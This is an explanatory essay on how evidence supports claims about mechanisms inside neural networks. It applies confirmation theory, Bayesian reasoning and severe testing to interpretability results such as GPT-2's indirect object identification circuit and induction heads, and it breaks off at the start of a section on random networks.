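# Evidence for mechanisms inside neural networks: confirmation, crucial experiments and natural kinds

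## Mechanisms, and what is studied inside a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what trained neural networks do by describing their internal parts and how those parts work together. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. An automated training procedure sets those numbers, so the people who build a network usually cannot say how it gets from an input to an output. Researchers measure and alter what happens inside a network and publish claims such as "this component copies names" or "these components form a circuit for that task".

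Such claims are hypotheses about how something works, and philosophers of science have long asked what it takes to support or refute hypotheses of this kind. Neural networks are an unusual subject for this question because a researcher can read every number in them, repeat every run exactly and change any quantity, but people still disagree about how they work.

### What a mechanism is

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), by the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, gives an early and much cited definition of mechanisms as organised entities and activities that are "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". One of its examples is chemical neurotransmission, the way one nerve cell signals to another. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap between the cells and bind to receptors on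 the second cell, changing its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. Organisation means their order and place. If the receptors were on the wrong side of the gap, the parts would be the same but no signal would get across.

Later authors dropped the requirement of regularity to include mechanisms that work only once or only some of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) quotes a consensus definition from Illari and Williamson, which requires only that the entities and activities be "organized in such a way that they are responsible for the phenomenon". Craver (2007) describes mechanisms at two levels. A system S does something, called its ψ-ing, and S contains parts, the Xs, each with its own activity, called its φ-ing. A mechanism, then, consists of parts and their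 activities, organised so that together they produce or constitute a phenomenon.

The phenomenon comes first in this scheme because it determines which parts belong to the mechanism and which are merely nearby. The parts need not be next to each other, but they must be doing something, because an object at rest is not a mechanism in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The candidate mechanism is therefore the computation that takes place when someone runs the network on an input, not the file of weights on a disk. Philosophers also distinguish the mechanism from any model of it. A circuit diagram is a model, and it may get the inputs and outputs right while describing only how the system might have worked.

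Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply this framework to neural networks. They argue that researchers should study complex trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking them down into functional components, locating these and manipulating them systematically. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that researchers in the field seek mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, but they doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as one whose explanations must be causal-mechanistic, concern structures that are really in the model, and be open to refutation.

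### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, called a logit, to every token that might come next. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. "Model internals" covers the weights, the activations and any structures researchers describe in terms of them.

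GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, as are most later language models. It has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

All these components add their results to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At each position, the stream begins as a numerical code for the token. Every layer then computes something from the current total and adds the result back in. The stream itself does no processing. Because the final total is a sum, a researcher can calculate, up to a rescaling step, how much a given head contributed to the score of a given word.

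What one head adds at position *i* is itself a weighted sum over positions *j*:

output at *i* = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The head computes these shares by matching a "query" vector from position *i* against a "key" vector from position *j*. Saying that a head "attends to" a word means only that the corresponding Aᵢⱼ is large. Once the shares are set, the fixed matrix W_O W_V determines what the head moves from position *j* to position *i*. A good description of a head therefore has to cover separately where it attends and what it moves.

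A feature is a property that, on some hypothesis, the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. Researchers look for directions because the individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Individual neurons in the MLPs are a more natural place to look, but many researchers now suspect that networks store features in superposition, as nearly perpendicular directions spread across many neurons. To find such features, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry will match one feature.

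Some authors use "feature" for a direction inside the network, and others use it for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the internal direction and "content" for the property it stands for. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is hypothesized to carry out one task.

Most of the evidence for features and circuits comes from a few methods. In probing, a researcher trains a small, separate classifier to predict a property of the input from the activations alone. Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value sampled from runs on other inputs. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen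 direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output shifts as the hypothesis predicts.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to trace, from input to output, how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The team generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

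A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the network does something similar with its attention heads, which they found by working backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the network on the original sentence, but computed the head's direct effect on the output scores using its activation from a second sentence with three unrelated names. The head's effect on other heads stayed the same. They call this path patching because it alters only one route out of a component.

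Patching three heads in the late layers sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attended mostly to "Mary". The team then tested what the heads' weight matrices do to names in general, and found that the input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Next they looked for the heads that affect where the name movers attend, then for the heads that provide input to those, until they reached heads that respond to the repetition of "John".

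The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Attends | Effect in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | from the word after the first "John" back to that "John" | copy information about "John" one step forward |
| Duplicate token heads | from the second "John" to the first | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction heads | from the second "John" to the word after the first | supply the same signal by another route |
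| S-inhibition heads | from the end of the sentence to the second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | from the end of the sentence to "Mary" | raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | like the name movers | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | in various ways | take over the copying if someone removes the name movers |

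Wang and colleagues put the size of the circuit at 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at every token position. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or about 18%, if each head is counted only once.

To test the circuit, they replaced every head outside it with its average activation over sentences with three unrelated names. They used averages instead of zeros because later parts of the network may depend on a head's typical output, and zero is an arbitrary value. With these replacements, the model produced 87% of its original logit difference. This figure is the circuit's reported faithfulness, meaning how closely a proposed circuit or explanation reproduces the full network's behaviour. They left the MLPs running, so the figure concerns only the attention heads. In a separate check, the model could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

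The 87% is weaker evidence than it looks, for reasons Wang and colleagues give themselves. When they removed all three name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads did the copying instead. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the full model than the 26-head circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46. So they could not have learned from faithfulness alone that the backup heads belong in the account.

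They therefore added a test of completeness. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small whichever set K of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The gap was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search that picked heads one at a time to maximize the gap found one of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so some of what the model does on this task lies outside the circuit.

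Researchers still use the indirect object identification task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small. The same model got 99.3% in 2022, so the difference must come from the prompts or the scoring, and a claim about "the mechanism for indirect object identification" has to specify both.

### Induction heads

The induction head is a more general device. Elhage and colleagues found it in very small transformers, with two layers of attention and no MLPs, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the definition precise in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. When the model is given a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again, an induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). For example, if the text contains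 A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict B next.

In the small models this takes two heads in different layers. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next token's position, so B's position also holds information about A. At the second A, the induction head attends to the position with that information and copies B from it.

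Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on random sequences rather than by its internal workings, because analysing the weights directly becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. Finding an induction head in a large model therefore does not show that the head uses the two-step mechanism. They also argue that induction heads account for most in-context learning, by which they mean the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They rate their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational in large ones.

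Later work has loosened the definition of induction heads and reported a further type. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies them by prefix matching alone, because in an earlier pruning experiment a model's copying ability declined almost linearly from the first heads removed. If nearly every head copies a little, copying does not distinguish a special class of heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words rather than single tokens. When they ablated the original, token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

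The induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit pass the tests of prefix matching and copying on random sequences. In the name task, however, they contribute a pointer to the position where "John" first appeared, and the researchers did not work out how the heads produce it. A head's behaviour on one kind of input can be a poor guide to its role in another mechanism.

### Four strengths of claim

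A claim like "this head handles repeated names" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. The S-inhibition heads illustrate each meaning.

1. Information is present in a part. A probe that recovered the position of the first "John" from these heads' output would establish this much.
2. The part makes a causal difference. Patching the route from these four heads to the name movers lowers the logit difference.
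3. The part has a stated role, here that of steering the name movers away from "John". After the patch, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".
4. The parts are organised in a stated way. Duplicate token and induction heads find where "John" first stood, the S-inhibition heads pass the position on, and the name movers attend elsewhere as a result.

A network may contain information that no later component uses, so a successful probe does not show that the information affects the output. Showing that a component affects the output does not establish what role it plays. Removing a television's fuse stops the picture, but the fuse does not produce the picture. A component can also affect the output without carrying the relevant information. For example, a head with a constant output carries no information about the names, yet setting that output to zero might still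 make the answer wrong.

Wang and colleagues have a rather good experiment for the fourth claim. They replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with output from sentences that carried a different position signal, and the logit difference fell at least 88% as far as it had when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Output from sentences with other names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. So this route carries mostly information about position and very little about names. The third claim is less well supported for the heads at the start of the route. The team lists checks it had no time for, including whether the weights of the duplicate token heads detect a match between two tokens.

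The weights of GPT-2 small specify exactly what it computes, but they don't identify any component as a name mover. "Name movers copy the name that was not repeated" is a short description that omits nearly all of this detail, and experiments are needed to test whether it omits the right things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this as a gap between levels, since researchers know the arithmetic completely but not the algorithm it carries out. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. A high score for behavioural faithfulness doesn't establish how the model is organised, since more than one circuit may achieve it.

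Checking every case isn't feasible either. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled subsets for their completeness test instead of trying them all. The number of possible sentences is far larger. We therefore need reasons to trust a short description on cases that nobody has run.

Wang and colleagues ran one such test on their circuit. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should make it err. They inserted a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, and GPT-2 small scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team concedes that someone who knew nothing about the circuit could have found these examples with enough effort.

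## Hypothetico-deductive confirmation

Wang and colleagues' test with the extra "Mary" follows an old pattern of scientific reasoning that philosophers call hypothetico-deductive (HD) confirmation. In this pattern, a hypothesis gains support when someone deduces a prediction from it and the prediction turns out to be correct.

### The definition

Sprenger, in *Confirmation and Induction*, states it in three conditions. Evidence e confirms hypothesis h relative to auxiliary assumptions k if

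1. h and k are consistent,
2. h and k together entail e,
3. k alone does not entail e.

Entailment means that e cannot be false if h and k are both true. The third condition prevents e from confirming h when the assumptions in k already guarantee e. If h and k entail that e is false, and k alone does not, then e disconfirms h. In all other cases e is neutral.

In the 1940s, Carl Hempel proposed a different account, confirmation by instances. On his view, evidence confirms a general claim if it entails what the claim says about the particular objects observed. For example, a head that both matches prefixes and copies confirms the claim that every head that matches prefixes also copies. But this claim is logically equivalent to "every head that does not copy does not match prefixes", so on Hempel's account a head that does neither also confirms it. This is his ravens paradox, in which a green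 apple confirms that all ravens are black. The HD definition mostly avoids the paradox because k can record how the researcher chose the object. If she picked a head from among the prefix matchers and then found that it copies, the copying confirms the claim.

A worse problem for anyone interested in mechanisms is that Hempel's account works only if the hypothesis and the evidence are about the same properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of Newton's law of gravitation. The law relates forces, masses and distances, but the evidence for it may be a description of spots on a telescope image. The law and the description share no terms, so under Hempel's criterion the spots neither confirm nor disconfirm the law. Similarly, a claim that one head passes on the identity of a token shares no terms with a table of attention shares. The HD account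 can connect the hypothesis to the evidence in such cases because k may include assumptions that mention both.

### Predicting where an induction head attends

The two-step mechanism behind induction heads in small models can serve as the hypothesis. The HD definition applies to it as follows.

- h: An earlier head writes into each position the identity of the token just before it. Head H looks for positions where that identity matches the current token, and copies the token it finds there.
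- k: The prompt consists of N different tokens, shown twice in the same order. A position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. If a head scores positions by a match of this kind, the best match receives nearly all of its attention.
- e: From position i in the second copy, H gives nearly all its attention to position i − N + 1.

If N = 5 and the prompt is A B C D E A B C D E, position 7 holds the second B, so H should look for an earlier position that follows a B. Positions 3 and 8 both follow a B, but position 8 comes after position 7, so H should attend to position 3, which is 7 − 5 + 1, and copy C. The same steps give the predicted position for every other token in the second copy. The assumptions in k do not entail e without h, because they do not include a head that looks for a match.

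*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) turns the prediction into a score, using 1,000 common tokens shown twice:

I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1 (the subscript n stands for N)

This score is the average share of attention that lands on the predicted position, so a head that fits perfectly scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head. By the definition, e confirms h.

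The score also depends on the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used random tokens because, in ordinary text, a head might attend to a word just because that word would plausibly come next. They also put a start-of-sequence token in front; without it, some heads that match prefixes in real text score unusually low. The presence of that token is therefore part of k.

In two-layer transformers, researchers can also compare the hypothesis h with the weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices that implement induction heads. In large models, researchers often have only the evidence e and must infer h from it.

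A drawback of the definition is that it doesn't allow for partial confirmation. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, described a more demanding test on two-layer models without MLPs. His team replaced an induction head's attention with an idealised pattern, in which the head attended only to the first token and to exact matches. If that were all the head did, the replacement should have recovered all the prediction quality lost by ablating the head. It recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. Most people would say that the simple description is roughly right but incomplete. Under the HD definition, the result disconfirms that description unless someone loosens the prediction first.

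The hypothetico-deductive account also deals badly with untested cases, which are what make a circuit claim useful. On this account, success on a million sentences confirms the hypothesis that the model works as claimed on every sentence. But those results count neither for nor against the prediction that it will do so on the next sentence, because that prediction doesn't entail any of them.

### Irrelevant conjunction

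Suppose e confirms h relative to k, and let c be any claim that is consistent with all three but has nothing to do with them. Then e also confirms "h and c". The derivation is short:

1. h and k entail e.
2. Adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid, so h, c and k together also entail e.
3. k alone still does not entail e.
4. h, c and k are consistent, by assumption.

All three conditions hold for "h and c". In Sprenger's example, an experiment on the wave nature of light confirms "light is an electromagnetic wave and the star Sirius is a giant bulb".

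An account of a circuit can easily include a part that contributes nothing to the prediction being tested, even if no one would publish a claim as irrelevant as the one about Sirius. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching" heads, which help an induction head choose the right continuation when a token has had several. Ablating one of these heads made the induction head much worse at finding the successor that fitted the context, though it still attended to successors of the current token in general. In a simple test where every token has only one successor, accounts with and without a context matching head predict the same attention pattern, so a high score confirms both.

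The added claim may also be the one people care about most. Let c be "the model's in-context learning depends on this head". A high induction score confirms h together with c, although c was not needed to derive the prediction. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, show that c needs its own evidence. They trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters with equal compute, some on natural text alone and others with short repeated snippets of random tokens mixed in. The forward-copying snippets reliably increased induction-head activity, but the models did not become consistently better at learning tasks from a few examples in the prompt. They then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, and in-context learning had the largest relative drop in the models trained only on natural text. So a training method can strengthen the signature of a mechanism without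 making the model more dependent on it.

The philosopher Theo Kuipers thinks irrelevant conjunction is tolerable. Since c and k do not entail e, the evidence supports only h and never confirms c by itself. This works once someone has separated h from c, but the irrelevant parts of a circuit explanation aren't labeled in advance. A researcher can find them by removing one component at a time from the explanation and checking whether the prediction still follows. If it does, the successful prediction is no evidence for that component.

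### The underdetermination theorem

The other defect is in the auxiliary assumptions, k. By the theorem, for practically any hypothesis h and any evidence e consistent with it, there is a k relative to which e confirms h. The proof uses the statement "if h, then e" as k, where the statement is false only when h is true and e is false.

1. h and k are consistent, because they amount to "h and e", which is consistent by assumption.
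2. h and k entail e.
3. k alone does not entail e, because k is also true when h and e are both false.

No choice of k works in step 3 unless h and e can be false at the same time. Hypotheses and evidence in actual research nearly always meet this condition.

Suppose h is "head H detects sarcasm", e is the attention pattern on repeated random tokens, and k is "if head H detects sarcasm, it attends to position i − N + 1". Then, on the hypothetico-deductive account, the observed pattern confirms that the head detects sarcasm.

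A ban on auxiliaries of this form would also exclude well-supported ones. The last assumption in the induction example, that the best match receives nearly all the attention, is also a conditional that leads from hypothesis to observation. But researchers have other grounds for it, since they know the formula that turns match scores into attention shares and can check how far apart the scores are. Nobody has any grounds for the conditional about sarcasm except that it yields the desired result.

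The physicist Pierre Duhem, who stressed that theories can be tested against observation only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, discussed a historical example. Wave theorists of light deduced diffraction and many other effects from their theory, while particle theorists kept revising their auxiliary assumptions until their theory implied the same effects. On the bare HD definition both camps could claim equal support, yet everyone could see that the particle theorists were patching their theory to save it. Duhem concluded that logic "is not the only rule for our judgments". Later philosophers proposed further rules, for instance that researchers must not have used e to build h and k, or that e must be improbable if h is false.

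### Adding probabilities

Bayesian confirmation theory replaces entailment with degrees of belief, which it treats as probabilities. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises its probability, that is, if P(h | e) is greater than P(h). Bayes' theorem gives the new value, with k taken for granted throughout:

P(h | e) = P(h) · P(e | h) / [P(h) · P(e | h) + P(not-h) · P(e | not-h)]

P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before the evidence e, and P(h | e) is the posterior, its probability given e. If h entails e, then P(e | h) = 1, and Bayes's theorem reduces to P(h | e) = P(h) / P(e). The posterior is then larger than the prior whenever the prior is above zero and e was not already certain. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* calls this the kernel of truth in the HD method. The less probable e was beforehand, the more it raises the probability of h.

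The numbers in the rest of this discussion of Bayes' theorem are invented. Suppose a researcher gives a circuit claim a prior of 0.5 and thinks the predicted result has a 0.95 chance of appearing if the claim is true. If the result appears, how much she learns depends on how often false claims would pass the same test.

| Prior | Posterior if P(e) is 0.6 when the claim is false | Posterior if P(e) is 0.05 when the claim is false |
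|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With a prior of 0.5, her probability rises to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.3), or about 0.61, after the first test, and to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or 0.95, after the second. The prediction, its success and the fit between claim and data are the same in both tests. But the first result should hardly change her mind, because the prediction would probably have succeeded even if the claim were false. Although the first test gives the claim little support, it is still good at exposing a false one, because a failed prediction would have lowered her probability from 0.5 to about 0.11.

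The same evidence can therefore be strong for one claim and weak for another. A score of 0.95 on random tokens is good evidence that a head matches prefixes, since a head that doesn't would rarely score so high. It is much weaker evidence that in-context learning depends on the head, since a head can score that high even if the model doesn't rely on it. In *Reading Without a Reader*, all eight models had a high-scoring head, but removing the top one had weak or non-significant effects on a copying measure of in-context learning in the GPT-2 family. Other heads may have made up for the loss, so this doesn't show that induction heads as a group are unimportant there.

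The problem of irrelevant conjunction also becomes less troublesome. Let c be an irrelevant claim with a probability of 0.5, independent of h and e. In the better of the two tests, h rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and "h and c" from 0.25 to 0.475, while c stays at 0.5. The evidence still confirms the conjunction, but it does not confirm c. Whether it confirms the conjunction less than it confirms h depends on the measure of support. The difference between posterior and prior is 0.45 for h and 0.225 for the conjunction, but the ratio of posterior to prior is 1.9 for both, which Sprenger considers a decisive objection to using that ratio as the measure.

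The trick behind the underdetermination theorem fails too. Suppose e and h are independent, and each has a probability of 0.5. Accepting the made-up auxiliary "if h, then e" rules out the case in which h is true and e is false, which lowers the probability of h to 0.33. Observing e then raises it back to 0.5. So e confirms h relative to the auxiliary, but the two steps together leave the probability of h unchanged.

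### Where the probabilities come from

The main objection to all this is that nobody knows what numbers to put in. There is no agreed prior for "these heads form the circuit for this task". P(e | not-h) is harder still, because "not-h" isn't a single hypothesis. It covers every other way the network might work, including ways no one has thought of, and its value is an average over all of them:

P(e | not-h) = Σ P(hᵢ | not-h) · P(e | hᵢ)

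For example, a head that always attends N − 1 positions back would produce the predicted pattern without matching anything. A researcher who hadn't thought of such a head would set P(e | not-h) too low. Once she has thought of it, she can vary N to test for it.

The usual reply about priors is that people who start at 0.1 and 0.9 end up close together after enough tests, provided that neither starts at zero and they agree on how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Going from 0.1 to above 0.95 takes two independent successes with the better of the two invented tests and twelve with the worse. Twelve runs with new random tokens but the same N are not independent, and are close to one test, because the head with the fixed offset passes them all. Some Bayesians would instead restrict which priors count as rational, perhaps to a single correct one, but Rudolf Carnap's attempt to derive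 them from logic ran into difficulties that many philosophers regard as insurmountable.

Swamping doesn't help with P(e | not-h). Likelihoodists therefore drop "not-h" and compare only hypotheses that someone has stated. On their view, e favours h₁ over h₂ if P(e | h₁) is greater than P(e | h₂). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* gives the version with priors, which compares P(h₁) · P(e | h₁) with P(h₂) · P(e | h₂). Comparing stated hypotheses is workable for circuits because researchers can usually say what a named rival predicts, but both hypotheses may still be wrong.

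Known evidence raises another difficulty. If researchers knew e before they thought of h, then P(e) = 1 and e cannot raise the probability of h. The standard example is the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about it for decades when Einstein explained it in 1915, yet people generally count it as evidence for his theory. Circuit researchers are often in this position, since many look at attention patterns before proposing a mechanism to explain them. One reply is that Einstein learned something new, that his theory entailed the known result. Critics answer that the orbit itself supported the theory, not Einstein's discovery of the entailment. Another reply is to use the probability e would have had for someone who didn't know it. For an attention pattern, this means estimating how much it would have surprised a researcher who hadn't seen the plot.

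## Severe tests and null comparisons

If a researcher sees an attention plot, thinks of a mechanism that would produce it and then reports that the mechanism predicts the plot, the plot could not have counted against the mechanism. Philosophers have proposed several stricter standards. Karl Popper wanted predictions that could easily have failed. Elie Zahar and John Worrall wanted evidence that nobody had used to build the hypothesis, and Deborah Mayo asks whether the test would have exposed the hypothesis if it were false.

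### Risky predictions

Popper denied that successful predictions make a theory probable. They can only corroborate it, by which he meant that the theory has survived serious attempts to refute it. How much a success counts depends on how unlikely the result was on background knowledge alone. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he suggested a measure of how severe a test is, which in the notation used so far reads:

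[P(e | h and k) − P(e | k)] / [P(e | h and k) + P(e | k)]

If h and k entail e, P(e | h and k) is 1. A result with a probability of 0.9 without h then scores about 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.05 scores about 0.90.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues ran a good test of their circuit when they added an extra "Mary" to the prompt. Another mention of the right name caused errors, which someone who knew nothing about the circuit would hardly have expected.

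The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that corroboration, as Popper defines it, only reports on past tests, so it gives no reason to expect that a theory will succeed on sentences nobody has tested it on. Popper replied that it is still rational to act on the theory that has best survived criticism, since we have nothing better to go on. Salmon thought this preference was either arbitrary or an unacknowledged use of the induction that Popper had rejected, and it is hard to see a third possibility.

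### Evidence that did not build the hypothesis

Imre Lakatos, a student and critic of Popper, at first held that a theory gains support only by predicting facts that nobody yet knew. By that rule, Mercury's orbit could not support Einstein's theory, because the orbit was already known. In 1973 Zahar proposed a better rule, that evidence supports a hypothesis if nobody used that evidence to construct it. Worrall developed this rule under the name "use-novelty". Einstein's theory has no adjustable constant that he could have set to fit Mercury's orbit, so under this rule the orbit supports the theory.

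A researcher might find a circuit by patching every head on a set of prompts and keeping the heads with the largest effects, then validate it by patching on the same prompts. This can make heads look important when they aren't. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads has any average effect on the task, but each measured effect varies with the sample of prompts. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the ten highest-scoring heads will average about 1.9 standard deviations above zero on the prompts she used, but about zero on new prompts.

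Her validation still has some value, because replacing all the other heads at once is a different measurement from patching heads one at a time, and it can fail even on the same prompts. But if she kept adding heads until the faithfulness looked acceptable, we learn nothing new from finding it acceptable. New prompts from the same templates would remove the sampling error, but the circuit might still depend on the templates. Wang and colleagues' sentences with the extra "Mary" were a stronger test, because their structure played no part in the search for the heads.

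Critics of use-novelty object that it makes evidential support depend on when a researcher saw the data. Two researchers could propose the same circuit, one before seeing the data and one after, and it seems odd that the data should support only the first researcher's proposal. Worrall answers that support depends on which parts of the hypothesis the data were used to fix, not on the researcher's state of mind. Prompts used to select the heads can show which heads to include, given that a small circuit exists, but they don't support the assumption that one exists.

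Mayo has a different complaint, that requiring use-novelty sometimes rules out good evidence. If someone averages the logit difference over 1,000 sentences and concludes that the average on those sentences is 3.5, the conclusion comes entirely from the data, but the data could hardly support it better.

### Severity

For Mayo, what matters is how easily the procedure could have led to a false conclusion. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) she says that h passes a severe test with result e if

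1. e fits h, and
2. the test would very probably have produced a result that fits h less well, if h were false.

The probability in the second condition belongs to the testing procedure, not the hypothesis. This gives her an answer to the problem of old evidence, since the probability doesn't depend on when the evidence was obtained. An average calculated from the data can be wrong only through an arithmetic error, but a story invented to fit an attention plot can very easily be wrong, because a person with some imagination will find a story for almost any plot.

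An obvious worry is that "if h were false" is as open-ended as the "not-h" in Bayes' theorem. Mayo replies that a good experiment addresses a narrow question, such as whether a difference is due to chance, and that the answers considered can then cover every possibility. This works, but it limits what a test can show, since a circuit that passes a severe test against chance has not passed one against a rival circuit.

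Colin Howson raised the problem of base rates. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 directions in a model represent some property, and that all 10 pass a test, but so do 1% of the rest. About 110 directions pass, and only 10 represent the property. Mayo answers that this proportion describes the pool of candidates and is not evidence about any one of them. She also counts the search as part of the procedure. A search through 10,000 directions would almost certainly find some that pass even if none represented the property, so the search as a whole is not a severe test. This second answer is the useful one for sparse autoencoders, which often have tens of thousands of entries.

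### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to give circuit claims error rates of this kind. They tested six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, which compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Two more, an induction circuit and a circuit for completing Python docstrings, came from toy transformers. The last two, from GPT-2 small, were Wang and colleagues' circuit and one that completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

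A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be very improbable under it. Shi and colleagues wrote null hypotheses that describe an ideal circuit:

- **Preserved behaviour:** on a random prompt, the circuit outscores the full model with a probability within 0.1 of one half.
- **Localisation:** if someone removes the circuit, the scores of the remaining network are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
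- **Minimality:** removing a given connection changes the circuit's score more than removing a useless connection does, in over 90% of comparisons. To get useless connections, the team added random paths to the circuit and took connections from those.

A circuit passes a test if the data do not reject the null hypothesis. For minimality, this has to hold for every connection tested, after a correction for the number of tests.

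| Circuit | Preserved behaviour | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, computing a proportion | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

These results are better evidence against the circuits that failed than for the ones that passed. The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a flawed circuit can pass because the sample was too small to reveal the flaw. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in the first two tests. The behaviour test also ignores the size of the differences between the circuit and the model. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far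 below it on the other half passes.

Two further tests set a lower standard. Their null hypothesis is that the circuit is nothing special. In the first, the team compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. The two circuits from GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. So the circuits that failed every ideal test are still far from arbitrary selections. However, the team could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in Wang and colleagues' circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

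The second test compares the damage from removing the circuit with that from removing a random one. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model. Strangely, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the greater-than circuit or Wang and colleagues' circuit when activations were replaced with those from similar prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

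### Running the methods on random networks

Running a method on a network that has learned nothing is the most direct way to measure how often the method finds a mechanism where there is none.

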